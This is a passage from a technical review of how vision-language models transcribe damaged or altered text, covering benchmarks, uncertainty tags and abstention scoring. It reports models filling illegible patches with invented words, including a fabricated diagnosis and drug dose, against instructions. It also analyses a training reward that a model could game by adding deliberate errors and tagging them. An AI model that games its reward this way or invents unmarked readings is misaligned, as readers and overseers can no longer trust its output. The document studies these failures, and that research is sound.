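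The same study gives a clear example of a prior that doesn't fit the text. GPT-4o inserted archaic letters in 59% of files, although Peter the Great's reforms had removed those letters from Russian print before these books appeared. Levchenko suggests that the models had learned to associate such letters with old Russian in general. A model's expectations can therefore make a transcription more archaic than the original, as well as more modern.

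### Human errors on difficult handwriting

If every good reader combines the marks on the page with expectations about the text, human errors should also lean towards probable text. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *WildHandBench*, compared 18 models with human readers on 500 handwritten documents, mostly in Chinese and English. They call an error prior-driven if a separate language model, Qwen3-8B-Base, rates the wrong text as more probable than the correct text. They also count all added text as prior-driven, regardless of its probability.

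By this measure, 63% to 91% of the models' errors were prior-driven, compared with 49% of the human errors. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models and humans fail in qualitatively different ways. But these figures average the rates for free text, tables and formulas. The models' rates for formulas were 88% to 98%, which the researchers think is probably due to the notation the models had to write in. On free text alone, the human rate was 67% and the models' rates were 53% to 84%, with eight of the 18 models below the human rate.

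The measure therefore does not distinguish people from models in ordinary transcription. It is also rough, because a purely visual misreading can produce a more common word by chance. Question marks written by a person also count as errors, which may have raised or lowered the human figure.

The more important difference is that the human reader used question marks. One doctor's note gave a diagnosis of acute mesenteric lymphadenitis and acute enteritis. The human reader put question marks for both, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the best overall score of the models, wrote colonic diverticulitis and colonic polyps. The doctor had written only that the patient should continue with oral medication, but the model wrote a named drug and a dose of 50 mg three times a day. The human reader could presumably also have guessed a common bowel complaint, but didn't put one in the transcription.

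### Correcting text for search

How much a prior should count depends partly on what the transcription is for. *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents* (Ehrmann, Boros and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition designed around search. Four teams used language models to correct OCR output from English, French and German newspapers and books of the seventeenth to twentieth centuries. The systems had only the faulty transcripts to work from, not the page images.

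The scoring ignored capitals, punctuation and layout, and the correct texts did not preserve features such as the long s. Ehrmann and colleagues explain that the competition valued the right word form above exact reproduction, because someone searching an archive needs to find the word. The measure was close to CER, but it counted added characters (I) in the denominator as well as the numerator, so it could not exceed 100%. With H as the number of correctly matched characters, the formula is:

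error rate = (S + D + I) / (H + S + D + I)

The best system, from a team at the National Library of France and the company Mistral AI, reduced this rate from 2.26% to 0.50%. The team further trained their model on about 80 billion tokens of the library's pre-1900 documents, along with other texts. They then fine-tuned it on examples of OCR errors and used automatic checks to catch suspicious corrections. The result supports the view that context improves transcription, particularly when the model's prior suits the period.

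Simpler systems were less reliable. One team prompted the model Qwen3-8B without further training, and it improved many more of the French passages than it made worse. The total error rate still rose from 1.76% to 1.85%, so a few bad rewrites must have outweighed many small repairs. Levchenko likewise found that correction without the image consistently made transcriptions worse, on a test that required exact historical spelling.

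The competition also provides little evidence about illegible text. The organisers removed documents with a CER above 15%, and most damaged words in the remaining documents still had most of their letters. Correcting these words is like supplying the "n" in "pounds" rather than a whole surname.

For other purposes, the same corrections can remove what the reader needs. Machidon and Machidon (2025), in *Comparing OCR Pipelines for Folkloristic Text Digitization*, used language models to correct Tesseract's output on Slovene texts. The models sometimes replaced dialect words with standard ones, for example changing "storjice" (stories) to "zgodbe". That may help someone searching for stories, but a folklorist studying the dialect loses the evidence. Invented names cause problems even for search. If the transcription has "Parker" for "Harker", a search for Harker misses the entry and a search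 for Parker returns it by mistake.

### A guess that looks like a reading

The main objection to this view is that Bayes' rule gives a probability for every candidate, while a transcription shows only the most likely text. Suppose a blot covers a surname, "Parker" has a probability of 10%, and every other name has less. "Parker" is then the best single guess, but it is wrong nine times in ten, and a reader of the transcription can't tell it from a name with a probability of 99%.

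This difficulty is not apparent in the Taylor example, where there are only two candidates and even the guess under the blot is right 95% of the time. Guesses at longer passages are less reliable. If each word in an eight-word phrase has a 60% chance of being right given the words before it, the whole phrase has only a 1.7% chance of being right. A fluent invented sentence is therefore almost certainly wrong, even when each word in it was the most likely choice.

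A defender can reply that this is a fault in how the system decides what to print. Bayes' rule does not require printing the most likely reading. Suppose a correct name earns one point, a gap scores zero and a wrong name loses nine points. Printing a name with probability p then gains p − 9(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only if p is above 90%. Under this scoring, the system should print "Taylor" on the blurred page, at 91%, but not "Parker", at 10%. CER creates almost the opposite incentive, as the ledger example showed.

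This reply seems right but incomplete. It means that a system can use context without printing every guess, but it depends on the model's probabilities being accurate. Even accurate probabilities don't show whether a reading comes from the marks on the page or from context. "Tayler" on the clear page has a probability of 98% and "Taylor" under the blot has 95%, but only the first reading rests on marks that spell the name. A historian studying how a family spelled its name could use only that reading as evidence.

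## The view that guessing is acceptable if the guess is marked

Manuscript editors have long printed their best guess at a doubtful word and marked it as a guess. On this view, a VLM may guess "Parker" where a blot covers the surname, but it is wrong to present the guess just like the surrounding words, which it could read. If the guess were marked, a historian would know to check the page before relying on the name.

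A marked guess can also be more useful than a blank. Every reader who finds "[illegible]" has to go back to the image, but a marked "Harker" lets someone searching for the Harker family find the entry and decide whether to look further. The model can still use context to read a faded "pounds", which keeps the transcription more accurate. Marking guesses also partly addresses the objection to the Bayesian account that a transcription shows the most likely text but not how likely it is.

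### Marks for doubtful and supplied text

*Doubts, Comments and Editorial Additions*, a published set of transcription guidelines, has an *unclear* tag for words that are on the page but hard to read. The transcriber adds a level of certainty (low, medium or high) and a reason. In the example, the transcriber reads a signature as "J. Henderson" with low certainty because the handwriting is difficult. Missing text that the transcriber can deduce with reasonable certainty goes in a separate *supplied* tag, also with a level of certainty. The *unclear* tag stays in the transcription permanently, while temporary queries go in comments.

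The tags belong to the Text Encoding Initiative, or TEI, a standard for encoding texts in machine-readable form. An older version of its guidelines also let editors state their confidence as a number between 0 and 1, but described this system as not yet complete or unambiguous. The tutorial *Module 6* describes further TEI tags for text that damage has made illegible or incomplete. A transcriber can use the *gap* tag to record that a word is missing, why, and roughly how long it was, without offering a reading.

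A transcriber could use all three tags for the surname in the ledger:

| State of the surname | Tag | Basis for the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Faded, with some letters visible | *unclear*, "Harker" | Marks on the page |
| Under a blot, but another entry records the same payment to John Harker | *supplied*, "Harker" | Context |
| Under a blot, with no other clue | *gap*, one word | No reading given |

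The invented "Parker" belongs in the last row. These guidelines allow supplied text only where the transcriber is reasonably certain, so an editor following them would not print "Parker" even with a mark. Editorial practice therefore supports marked guesses only when there are good grounds for them.

### Why scoring discourages marks

A VLM can write a mark as easily as any other text, but on the Uruguayan pages models filled an unreadable patch with plausible words despite an instruction to write "[ilegible]". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe similar behaviour in a text-only task in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3 to give one author's birthday only if it knew the date. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

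Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so a model never scores better by abstaining, however unsure it is. A guess with a 10% chance of being right, for example, scores 0.1 points on average. Developers tune their models to do well on such tests, so the models learn to guess. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the other gave partial credit.

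They propose choosing a confidence threshold t, deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and stating the rule in the instructions. If p is the probability that a guess is right, its average score is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t. The nine-point penalty in the earlier "Parker" example is the case t = 0.9. The table shows how other thresholds affect a poor guess and a fairly good one.

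| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Average score at p = 10% | Average score at p = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −8 | −1 |

The paper lists a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.

None of the ten benchmarks was an OCR test, and a transcription earns partial credit instead of being marked right or wrong. But CER discourages blanks even more than right-or-wrong scoring does, as the ledger example showed. A guess no longer than the hidden name never scores worse than a blank, even if it has no chance of being exactly right, because a wrong letter and a missing letter each count as one error. A mark around the guess also raises the CER unless the scorer removes marks first.

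The training examples for OCR probably encourage guessing too. According to *Seeing is Believing?*, researchers preparing instruction data for VLMs generally assume the images are undamaged. If a developer blurs a clean page and keeps the full original text as the correct answer, the model learns to write every word, including those the blur has made completely illegible.

Under Kalai and colleagues' rule, a model either answers or abstains, but it could also give a marked guess. Suppose an unmarked reading earns one point if right and loses three if wrong, while a marked reading earns half a point if right and loses nothing if wrong. A marked reading then scores better on average than a blank whenever its probability of being right is above zero, so even "Parker", at 10%, would be worth printing with a mark. It also scores better than an unmarked reading whenever that probability is below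 about 86%.

That result depends on marked errors being harmless. If a wrong marked name loses 0.2 points, perhaps because some readers copy it without the mark, a marked guess gains 0.5p − 0.2(1 − p) points on average. This is positive only if p is above about 29%, so "Parker" should be left out. The case for a blank gets stronger the more often people ignore or lose the marks.

### Chow's reject rule

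Researchers in character recognition studied the choice between answering and abstaining long before language models existed. In *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, Chow (1957) described a system in which the designer assigns a penalty to each possible outcome and the system chooses the output with the lowest expected penalty. The system had an output channel for each character and a separate one for rejection, which it used when it declined to name the character.

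Highleyman (1962) describes a simple version in which an error costs c, a rejection costs a smaller amount c₀, and a correct answer costs nothing. If the likeliest character has probability p, naming it costs c(1 − p) on average. The system should therefore reject the character when:

c(1 − p) > c₀, or equivalently p < 1 − c₀/c

Kalai and colleagues' scoring leads to the same rule. Compared with a correct answer, "I don't know" loses one point and an error loses 1 + t/(1 − t) = 1/(1 − t) points. Putting c₀ = 1 and c = 1/(1 − t) into Highleyman's version gives a threshold of t. They add the argument that current tests set t to zero and the proposal to state the threshold in the instructions.

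Some earlier OCR tests allowed for rejection, which ordinary CER does not. For the First Census OCR Systems Conference, the US standards agency NIST scored over 115 sets of results on separate handwritten characters. Most came with confidence values, and most of the others came with a file that marked each character 0 or 1. NIST counted a character marked 1 as rejected instead of right or wrong. It could then plot each system's error rate against its rejection rate. Chow (1970) analyses this tradeoff mathematically in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*.

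The rule works only if the system's probabilities are accurate, and a VLM's probabilities are harder to interpret than those of a program that classifies one character at a time. Suppose a model writes the surname under the blot as two tokens, "Par" and "ker". It might give "Par" a low probability and "ker" a high one, because "ker" often follows "Par". A program that checked each token separately could then flag only the first half of the name, although the whole name was a guess. A VLM's internal states may hold better signals. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), detectors trained on these states reached an average abstention accuracy of 0.825 on questions about text in images and video.

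### Training a model to tag its own errors

Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026) put the marked-guess view into practice in *Teaching VLMs to Admit Uncertainty in OCR from Lossy Visual Inputs*. Like Kalai and colleagues, they attribute guessing to training that emphasises accuracy. Their model transcribes the whole image and adds uncertainty tags as it writes.

Paper Notes' *Teaching VLMs to Admit Uncertainty in OCR from Lossy Visual Inputs*, a third-party summary of the paper, describes training in two stages. In the first, the original model (Qwen2.5-VL-7B in the main experiment) transcribes damaged images, and a program compares each transcription with the correct text and inserts tags around the errors. If the model wrote "Paid to John Parker 40 pounds" when the correct name was Harker, the program would leave "Parker" in the training example and tag it. If the model left out a word, the program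 would tag the nearest word.

The errors stay in the examples because the model will later have to tag its own text, including its mistakes. If the program corrected them first, the model would learn to put tags around correct words. Training on faulty transcriptions could also make the model read worse, so the researchers mixed in clean images with correct transcriptions. This stage used 48,000 pairs of images and text.

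The second stage trains the model on 107,520 images with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method. For each image, the model writes several transcriptions, and a program gives each one a reward. Training then makes transcriptions with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. GRPO suits tags because a tag has to open and close in the right places, and the program can check that only from the complete transcription.

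Paper Notes gives the reward as:

R = max{0, (1 − e) + λ × η × e × F}

Here e is the error rate, measured as edit distance scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so the first term rewards accuracy. F measures the quality of the tags. It combines precision, the share of tagged words that are wrong, with recall, the share of wrong words that have tags:

F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

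The researchers set β to 0.5, which gives precision more weight and so discourages tags on correct words. The factor η is normally 1 but drops to 0.5 if the output and the correct text differ in length by a ratio of more than 1.3. Without this reduction, the model could omit a long passage and earn credit for a tag beside the gap.

The weight λ determines how much good tagging can make up for errors. Guan and colleagues set it to 0.9. At 1, perfect tags would make up for errors completely, and a model could gain by writing easy errors and tagging them. The table shows this for a 100-word text, assuming that no correct word is tagged.

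| Transcription | Reward at λ = 0.9 | Reward at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Ten errors, all tagged | 0.990 | 1.000 |
| Ten errors, five tagged | 0.975 | 0.983 |
| The same ten errors and tags, plus ten deliberate errors, all tagged | 0.969 | 0.988 |
| Ten errors, none tagged | 0.900 | 0.900 |

Adding ten deliberate errors to a transcription with five tagged errors raises the reward at λ = 1 and lowers it at λ = 0.9. The same effect appeared in practice when λ was 1. Tag quality on the test set rose to 0.811, compared with 0.685 in the main result, but transcription accuracy fell from 0.839 to 0.767.

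According to Paper Notes, a weight below 1 makes any extra error reduce the reward, even if the model tags it perfectly. But the formula guarantees only that the highest possible reward falls as errors increase. A model that has tagged none of its ten errors can raise its reward from 0.900 to 0.923 by deliberately adding an eleventh and tagging it. Tagging one of the existing errors would raise the reward slightly more, to 0.932, but the model would first have to find one. The first stage of training probably helps, because the model starts the second stage with some ability to find its mistakes. Without the first stage, it almost never produced useful tags, and their quality score was 0.009.

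### How many errors the tags catch

The test set, Blur-OCR, has 2,048 images made from texts in Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly old books. The researchers added noise, blur, background textures and obstructions, and lowered the resolution. Paper Notes gives the following results, counted in words. Tag F1 runs from 0 to 1 and, unlike F in the reward, weights precision and recall equally.

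| System | Tag F1 | Transcription accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.039 | 0.734 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.163 | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.205 | 0.733 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, tags based on entropy | 0.410 | 0.840 |
| Ensemble of five models | 0.491 | 0.826 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained to tag | 0.685 | 0.839 |

Entropy measures how widely a model's probability is spread over the possible next tokens, so high entropy suggests uncertainty. An ensemble compares the outputs of several models and treats disagreement as a warning. Both methods did much better than the general-purpose models but worse than the trained model, which lost almost no accuracy.

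Claude Opus 4 got roughly 27% of the words wrong. If it had tagged every word, its precision would have been about 0.27 and its recall 1, for an F1 of about 0.42, twice its actual score. Qwen2.5-VL-7B made fewer errors, so tagging every word would have given it an F1 of only about 0.28. Its entropy tags therefore carried some information about where the errors were, and its trained tags carried much more.

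The general-purpose models date from 2024 and 2025, so their successors may do better. They also weren't trained to use these tags, while the 7B model was trained on many images with the same kinds of artificial damage. The comparison shows that training can teach a 7B model to tag its errors on such images, but larger models may still have some information about their own errors.

Even the trained model left 38% of the wrong words untagged (its recall was 0.620). That recall and the F1 of 0.685 imply a precision of about 0.77. In a transcription of 1,000 words, the model would make about 160 errors, tag 100 of them and miss 60. It would also tag about 30 correct words. For a reader who relied only on the untagged words, about 7% would be wrong, compared with 16% in a transcription with no tags.

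That is a useful improvement, but readers might take an unmarked word as guaranteed to be correct, and it is far from that. Once some errors are marked, readers may also check the unmarked words less carefully. It also matters which errors the model misses. Sixty missed errors in words such as "the" and "of" would do much less damage than 60 in names and amounts, but the published F1 counts every word equally.

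### Rewarding blanks on identity cards and prescriptions

*Seeing is Believing?* takes a stricter approach. Its test, KIE-HVQA, uses questions about damaged documents, including identity cards, invoices and prescriptions. In one example, a blemish on a food label hides the second digit of the carbohydrate content. Qwen2-VL-7B answers "54.1g", while the trained model writes the 5, a marker for the hidden digit, and ".1g".

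The reward sorts characters into three classes. The model must copy clear characters and leave out those that nobody could recognise. It must also transcribe partly hidden characters that a person could still recognise, but flag them as damaged. In the worked example, the "e" in "Beautiful" is partly hidden and the "ti" is completely hidden. The model should flag the "e" and leave a gap for the "ti", even though any reader could supply those letters. An editor following the guidelines for doubtful text could put "ti" in a *supplied* tag instead.

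A program calculates the reward by measuring how closely three parts of the output match the correct answer: the clear characters, the unclear characters and the final reading. Each similarity is one minus the number of edits divided by the length of the longer text, as in *CHURRO*.

The program computes a weighted sum of the three similarities. The paper also gives a version of the reward that multiplies this sum by a factor based on the number of characters in each category. All three parts seem useful. Rewarding only the clear characters gave a score of 44.15% for unclear characters, compared with 61.34% under the full reward.

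The model began as Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It first learned from worked examples of reasoning about damaged words and then went through GRPO. The test has 400 items, and the main results are:

| Model | Clear characters | Unclear characters | Final reading | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.78% | 36.13% | 31.74% | 30.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.94% | 34.64% | 33.53% | 35.03% |
| Trained model, first stage only | 49.65% | 57.25% | 49.72% | 52.20% |
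| Trained model, both stages | 55.45% | 61.34% | 57.35% | 58.05% |

The version of *Seeing is Believing?* published at NeurIPS 2025 reports a gain of about 28 percentage points over GPT-4o, which matches these averages. The lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the models without this training, is 23 points. Most of the gain came from the first stage, and reinforcement learning added about six points.

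Part of this gain in what the paper calls "hallucination-free accuracy" probably comes from the trained model's practice with the answer format the test requires, rather than from fewer hallucinations. GPT-4o scored only 22.78% on clear characters, where there was no reason to abstain. It could probably read them, since in the same study it scored 180, 167 and 163 points on three standard tests of reading text in images, fairly close to the trained model's 180, 179 and 183.

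The gain over the original model is also hard to establish. The main results have no row for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They have one for an "8B" version, but its figures match the 72B version's in every column, which looks like an error.

### Likely errors and illegible text

These two rewards treat a blot over the surname "Harker" differently. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* explains that KIE-HVQA tests whether a model recognises that the visual evidence is gone. Guan and colleagues train their model to recognise where its transcription is wrong.

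| Output at the blot | Guan and colleagues' reward | KIE-HVQA reward |
|---|---|---|
| "Harker", unmarked | Full credit | Loses credit for writing hidden letters |
| "Harker", marked | Loses credit for an unnecessary tag | Loses credit for writing hidden letters |
| "Parker", marked | Earns credit for tagging an error | Loses credit for writing hidden letters |
| A mark and no name | Earns credit for tagging an omission | Full credit |

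Under Guan and colleagues' rules, a tag means that the text is probably wrong. Paper Notes explicitly states that a correct completion from context should have no tag, even in a blurred area, so an untagged word isn't necessarily one the model could see. These rules suit someone who wants an accurate text with as few warnings as possible.

Marking only the words whose probability falls below a threshold does not suit a historian who needs to know where the text came from. "Taylor" under the blot had a probability of 95%, so any threshold below that would leave it unmarked, and it would look the same as a "Taylor" written clearly on the page.

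KIE-HVQA avoids this, but it also loses useful completions such as the "ti" in "Beautiful". Two kinds of tag would be better than either scheme. A model could put one around doubtful readings of visible marks and the other around text it supplied from context, as editors do. Training such a model would require examples that record whether each word is right and whether its characters are legible. Researchers could make these examples by damaging clean pages, since they would know the original text and where the damage fell.

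Both studies also started mostly with readable text or images and damaged them artificially, so neither shows how well tags work on old paper. Real pages can have faded ink, writing that shows through from the other side and unfamiliar handwriting. A model trained to tag wrong words in blurred print may fail to tag the repetition loops, formatting code and wrong-script text that Karamolegkou and colleagues found on real scans.

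Blur-OCR may also make guessing look more reliable than it would be in an archive. Language models' training data probably includes many Project Gutenberg books, so a model might restore a hidden line from memorized text. That line would be correct and rightly have no tag under Guan and colleagues' rules. With a private letter, the model would have no memorized text to draw on, but its guesses could be just as fluent.

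### A test on real archives

Testing whether the tags transfer requires pages that are partly illegible but whose correct text is known from another source. Some parish registers and legal documents survive in two copies, and one may be clear where the other is damaged. Researchers would have to check that the copies agree where both are legible, because copyists made changes. For other pages, special photography can sometimes recover faded ink. The model would see only the damaged copy or the ordinary photograph.

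*How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026), a study of scientific figures, suggests a way to sort damaged words. Its researchers blurred some labels that nobody could then recover, and others that a capable model could work out from the rest of the figure, such as a legend entry that the colours identify. GPT-4o proposed the labels to blur, and people reviewed every choice.

In an archive, the damage is already there, so transcribers would have to do the sorting. At least two of them, working separately from the damaged image alone, could label each word as legible, doubtful but visible, illegible but clear from context, or illegible with no good clue. Researchers would then run the tagging model without any further training on the archive. They should also run the original model with tags based on entropy, to see whether the training still helps. Four measurements would matter most:

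- the share of wrong words without a tag, compared with 38% on Blur-OCR
- the share of tags on correct words, compared with about 23%
- the error rate in the untagged text, with names, dates and amounts counted separately
- the share of illegible words that the model filled in without a tag, whether or not the guess was right

The first three measurements would show whether the tags work as warnings of error. If the results stayed close to the Blur-OCR figures and beat the entropy tags, the training would have transferred. If the model tagged misread words but missed most of the invented names, it would have failed where readers most need a warning, even with a good overall F1. The last measurement would show whether a reader can assume that the model read an untagged word from the page. Guan and colleagues did not train the model to mark illegible text, so a poor result on that measurement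 would not mean that the training had failed.

Such a test would not need to be very large. With 400 wrong words and a true recall of 62%, chance alone would usually move the measured recall by no more than about five percentage points. But the words should come from many pages and several writers, because errors on one badly damaged page tend to have the same cause.

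## How far the output comes from the page and how far from context

A transcription does not show whether a word came from the marks on the page or from what the model expected. Researchers can separate the two by changing one and keeping the other fixed. If they misspell a word on a clear page and the model writes the usual spelling, it probably relied more on expectation than on the marks. They can also keep the word and change what surrounds it, so that any change in the output must come from the surroundings.

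### Altered words on printed pages

Five researchers at Amazon have published two studies titled *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*. The shorter one uses 1,706 documents, of which 891 are academic papers and the rest come from GitHub, a site for sharing software. The researchers altered about 12% of the words in the average paper, turned the result into page images and asked each model to transcribe them. They made three altered versions of each document:

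- **Scrambled:** the inner letters change places, so "standard" becomes "sdanartd".
- **Look-alike:** similar letters replace the originals, as in "stsnbard".
- **Random:** random letters replace the whole word, as in "xkpmewqi".

A faithful transcription keeps the altered word. The table shows how many points F1 rose or fell on the altered academic papers compared with the unaltered ones. F1 combines the share of a model's words that are correct with the share of the document's words that it found.

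| System | F1, scrambled | F1, look-alike | F1, random | Errors that restored the original, scrambled | Errors that restored the original, look-alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | −11.38 | −14.18 | −9.88 | 54.1% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | −6.48 | −12.44 | −1.91 | 69.0% | 80.2% |
| DeepSeek-OCR-2 | −8.71 | −8.49 | −4.71 | 44.9% | 37.9% |
| MinerU2.5 | −3.15 | −7.64 | −2.20 | 18.4% | 49.6% |
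| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 | −0.37 | −2.90 | +0.39 | 33.1% | 62.8% |
| GLM-OCR | +0.23 | −1.63 | +0.52 | 25.0% | 66.3% |
| Tesseract | +0.35 | −0.18 | −0.82 | 0.0% | 14.7% |

The two Qwen models, which are general-purpose VLMs, lost the most on look-alike letters. The next four are VLMs built for OCR, and their losses ranged from large to almost none. Tesseract, the only conventional engine here, hardly changed.

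The last two columns give shares of the altered words that a system got wrong, not of all altered words. Two thirds of GLM-OCR's errors on look-alike words restored the original, but its F1 fell by only 1.63 points, so it can't have made many such errors. Tesseract's 0% means only that none of its errors on scrambled words restored the original. It doesn't support the researchers' statement that Tesseract always transcribed scrambled and random words correctly.

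Given Tesseract's 14.7%, some of the VLMs' restored words are probably ordinary misreadings too. A program that misreads a substituted letter as the one it replaced can restore the original word with little help from a language prior.

### How often models restore a word

The longer version of *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* tests 15 systems on FaithC4, its set of altered pages in English, Chinese and Korean, and gives separate error rates for altered and unaltered words. Multiplying the error rate on altered words by the share of errors that restored the original gives a rough estimate of how many of all scrambled English words the models restored.

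| System | Scrambled words misread | Errors that restored the original | Restored, of all scrambled words |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-4B | 10.40% | 46.4% | 4.8% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 4.81% | 58.6% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 3.95% | 31.3% | 1.2% |
| LightOnOCR-2-1B | 1.96% | 53.7% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.37% | 24.0% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.60% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Tesseract | 0.69% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

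On clear print, these systems copied between 89.6% and 99.4% of the scrambled words. Rewriting is much rarer than it appears from the shares of errors. An English page in FaithC4 has about 44 scrambled words, and Qwen3-VL-4B would restore one such word every two pages.

The same model's error rate on unaltered words rose from 0.40% on the original pages to 2.93% on the scrambled ones, or about 16 words a page. The researchers suggest that these errors and the rewriting share a cause. That is possible, since the nonsense becomes part of the context for later words. But the rate also counts omitted words, so a few pages with skipped passages could account for much of the rise.

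The researchers report that general-purpose VLMs degrade most and conventional OCR least in all three languages, but some individual results don't fit this pattern. Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose model, changed less than Tesseract in English, and Qwen3-VL-4B did not get worse at all in Chinese.

### Misspelled signs and weaker marks

Models correct a misspelled word much more often when the rest of the picture also suggests the usual spelling. *When VLMs Trust Context* (Cheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) introduces SceneFaith, a benchmark built from 781 generated images. Each contains a misspelled word in a scene that suggests the correct spelling, such as "dolphiin" on a sign beside a dolphin. A red outline marks the word, and the prompt asks the model to return only the text inside it. The researchers accepted an image only after checking that the misspelling could be read from the outlined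 area alone.

Each answer falls into one of three classes. A literal answer copies the misspelling, a conventional answer gives the usual word, and any other answer counts as other. The third class matters because a model that rarely substitutes the usual word can still misread the text. GPT-5.5 and Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct both gave the conventional word for 19.46% of the images, but GPT-5.5 copied 78.10% of the misspellings and Qwen copied 62.23%, which leaves 2.44% and 18.31% of their answers in the third class.

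All 15 models rewrote some clear words. The rate ranged from 8.45% for Gemini 3.1 Flash to 58.51% for InternVL3-38B, with a mean of about 26%. These rates are far higher than those on the FaithC4 pages, partly because the researchers chose images in which the scene and the spelling conflict. They are therefore a poor guide to how often a model would rewrite an ordinary sign.

Cheng and colleagues then blurred the word and left the scene sharp. For an outlined box 100 pixels high, the moderate blur has a standard deviation of 3 pixels and the strong blur 6 pixels. They also tested clear and moderately blurred words with everything outside the outline replaced by plain grey, and clear words cropped out of the image. The table gives the percentage of conventional answers for the four models tested under all these conditions.

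| Model | Full scene, clear | Full scene, moderate blur | Full scene, strong blur | Grey, clear | Grey, moderate blur | Cropped, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 29.58 | 45.33 | 60.69 | 11.01 | 20.87 | 5.63 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8.96 | 18.44 | 54.67 | 2.43 | 10.76 | 2.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.16 | 22.66 | 43.02 | 2.56 | 11.40 | 3.59 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking | 44.43 | 51.47 | 59.72 | 24.33 | 25.61 | 7.55 |

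Rewriting increased with blur, as expected under the contextual view. Gemini 3.5 Flash's output rarely followed the scene when the word was clear, but did so more than half the time under strong blur. Mild blur slightly lowered Claude's rate, from 12.16% to 10.37%. All 15 models had higher rates under moderate blur than on clear words, although InternVL3-38B's increase was small enough to be chance.

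These answers are less certain evidence about faithfulness when the word is blurred. Cheng and colleagues did not fully check whether the blurred words were still readable, and they had no human readers for comparison. If a blur hides the difference between "ieopard" and "leopard", a sensible person looking at a picture of a leopard would also write "leopard".

Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) reduced the visual evidence in a different way in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, a study of DeepSeek-OCR. This VLM compresses a page image into a small number of vectors, called visual tokens, and its Tiny, Small and Base modes use progressively more of them. The researchers rendered 112 English pages as clean images and replaced key words with absurd ones. In one sentence, they changed "Speaker" to "Squeaker" and "repeated" to "rebound", which DeepSeek-OCR read as "Square" and "rebroadcast".

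Average precision, the measure of accuracy, fell by 11.2 points in Tiny mode, 3.7 in Small mode and 0.6 in Base mode. The rendered pages were the same in every mode, but the modes also differ in the resolution at which the model processes them. The model therefore depended more on context when it had less visual detail, even though a person could have read every word on the pages.

### The effect of the surroundings

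The grey images give the clearest estimate of how much the scene contributes, because they leave the word's pixels, size and position unchanged. GPT-5.2's rewriting rate on clear words fell from 29.58% to 11.01%, so nearly two thirds of it depended on the scene. Most of the answers that were no longer rewritten became correct. GPT-5.2's literal accuracy rose by 16.90 points, and Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking's rose by 20.36.

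Cropping lowered the rates further for three of the four models. It also enlarged small words, so part of the improvement may come from better resolution.

Blur still increased rewriting on grey images for every model except Qwen, whose rate barely changed. These images had no scene to suggest the usual word, so either the rest of the word and the model's vocabulary must have been enough to suggest it, or the blur caused misreadings that happened to produce it.

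Removing a scene can itself affect how often a model rewrites text, though. In a further test, Cheng and colleagues placed identical patches of text in pairs of scenes. One scene suggested the usual word, and the other presented the string as an identifier to be copied exactly. Across 11 models and 150 pairs, the models rewrote an average of 11.15% of the patches in the suggestive scenes and 6.85% in the others. GPT-5.2 rewrote 17.33% and 7.33%, respectively, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote 0.67% in both. But when the researchers put the same patches on plain grey, Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct rewrote 36.67% of them, more than twice its rate in the suggestive scenes. Perhaps a patch of text on a blank background is unusual enough to cause errors itself.

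Words elsewhere on a page can also end up in the answer. For FaithC4, the researchers highlighted one word on each of 500 English pages and asked Qwen3-VL-4B what it was. When the word had been altered, the model gave an unrelated word about 4% of the time, often one central to the page's topic. On a page about disruptive innovation, it answered "innovation" for an altered "Leonardo". The researchers attribute these answers to the altered word becoming unreadable. But the model also gave an unrelated answer for 2.8% of the unaltered words, so it may often have failed to find the highlight.

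### Which words models replace

If models weigh the printed marks against what the context makes likely, they should restore the usual word more often when it is much more probable than the printed one. Cheng and colleagues tested this by ranking the 781 words by how much more probable the usual spelling was than the misspelling according to DistilGPT2, a small text-only language model. The 15 models rewrote 38.03% of the words in the top fifth and 20.47% in the bottom fifth.

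Once the researchers had accounted for this gap, the frequency of the usual word made no clear difference. That fits Bayes' rule, where only the relative probability of the two readings matters. The correlation is modest (0.255), which is unsurprising because the researchers used DistilGPT2 to approximate the probabilities of 15 different models.

Word length seems to have opposite effects in the two benchmarks. In SceneFaith, models rewrote 14.27% of words with four or five letters and 45.02% of those with ten or more. In the highlighted-word test, Qwen3-VL-4B restored 8% to 10% of scrambled words with four to six letters and none with eight or more.

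The kind of damage probably explains the difference. SceneFaith usually changes one or two characters, so a longer word keeps more of its letters in place. Scrambling moves all the inner letters, so a longer word loses more of its shape. In both cases, models restore words that still look like the original.

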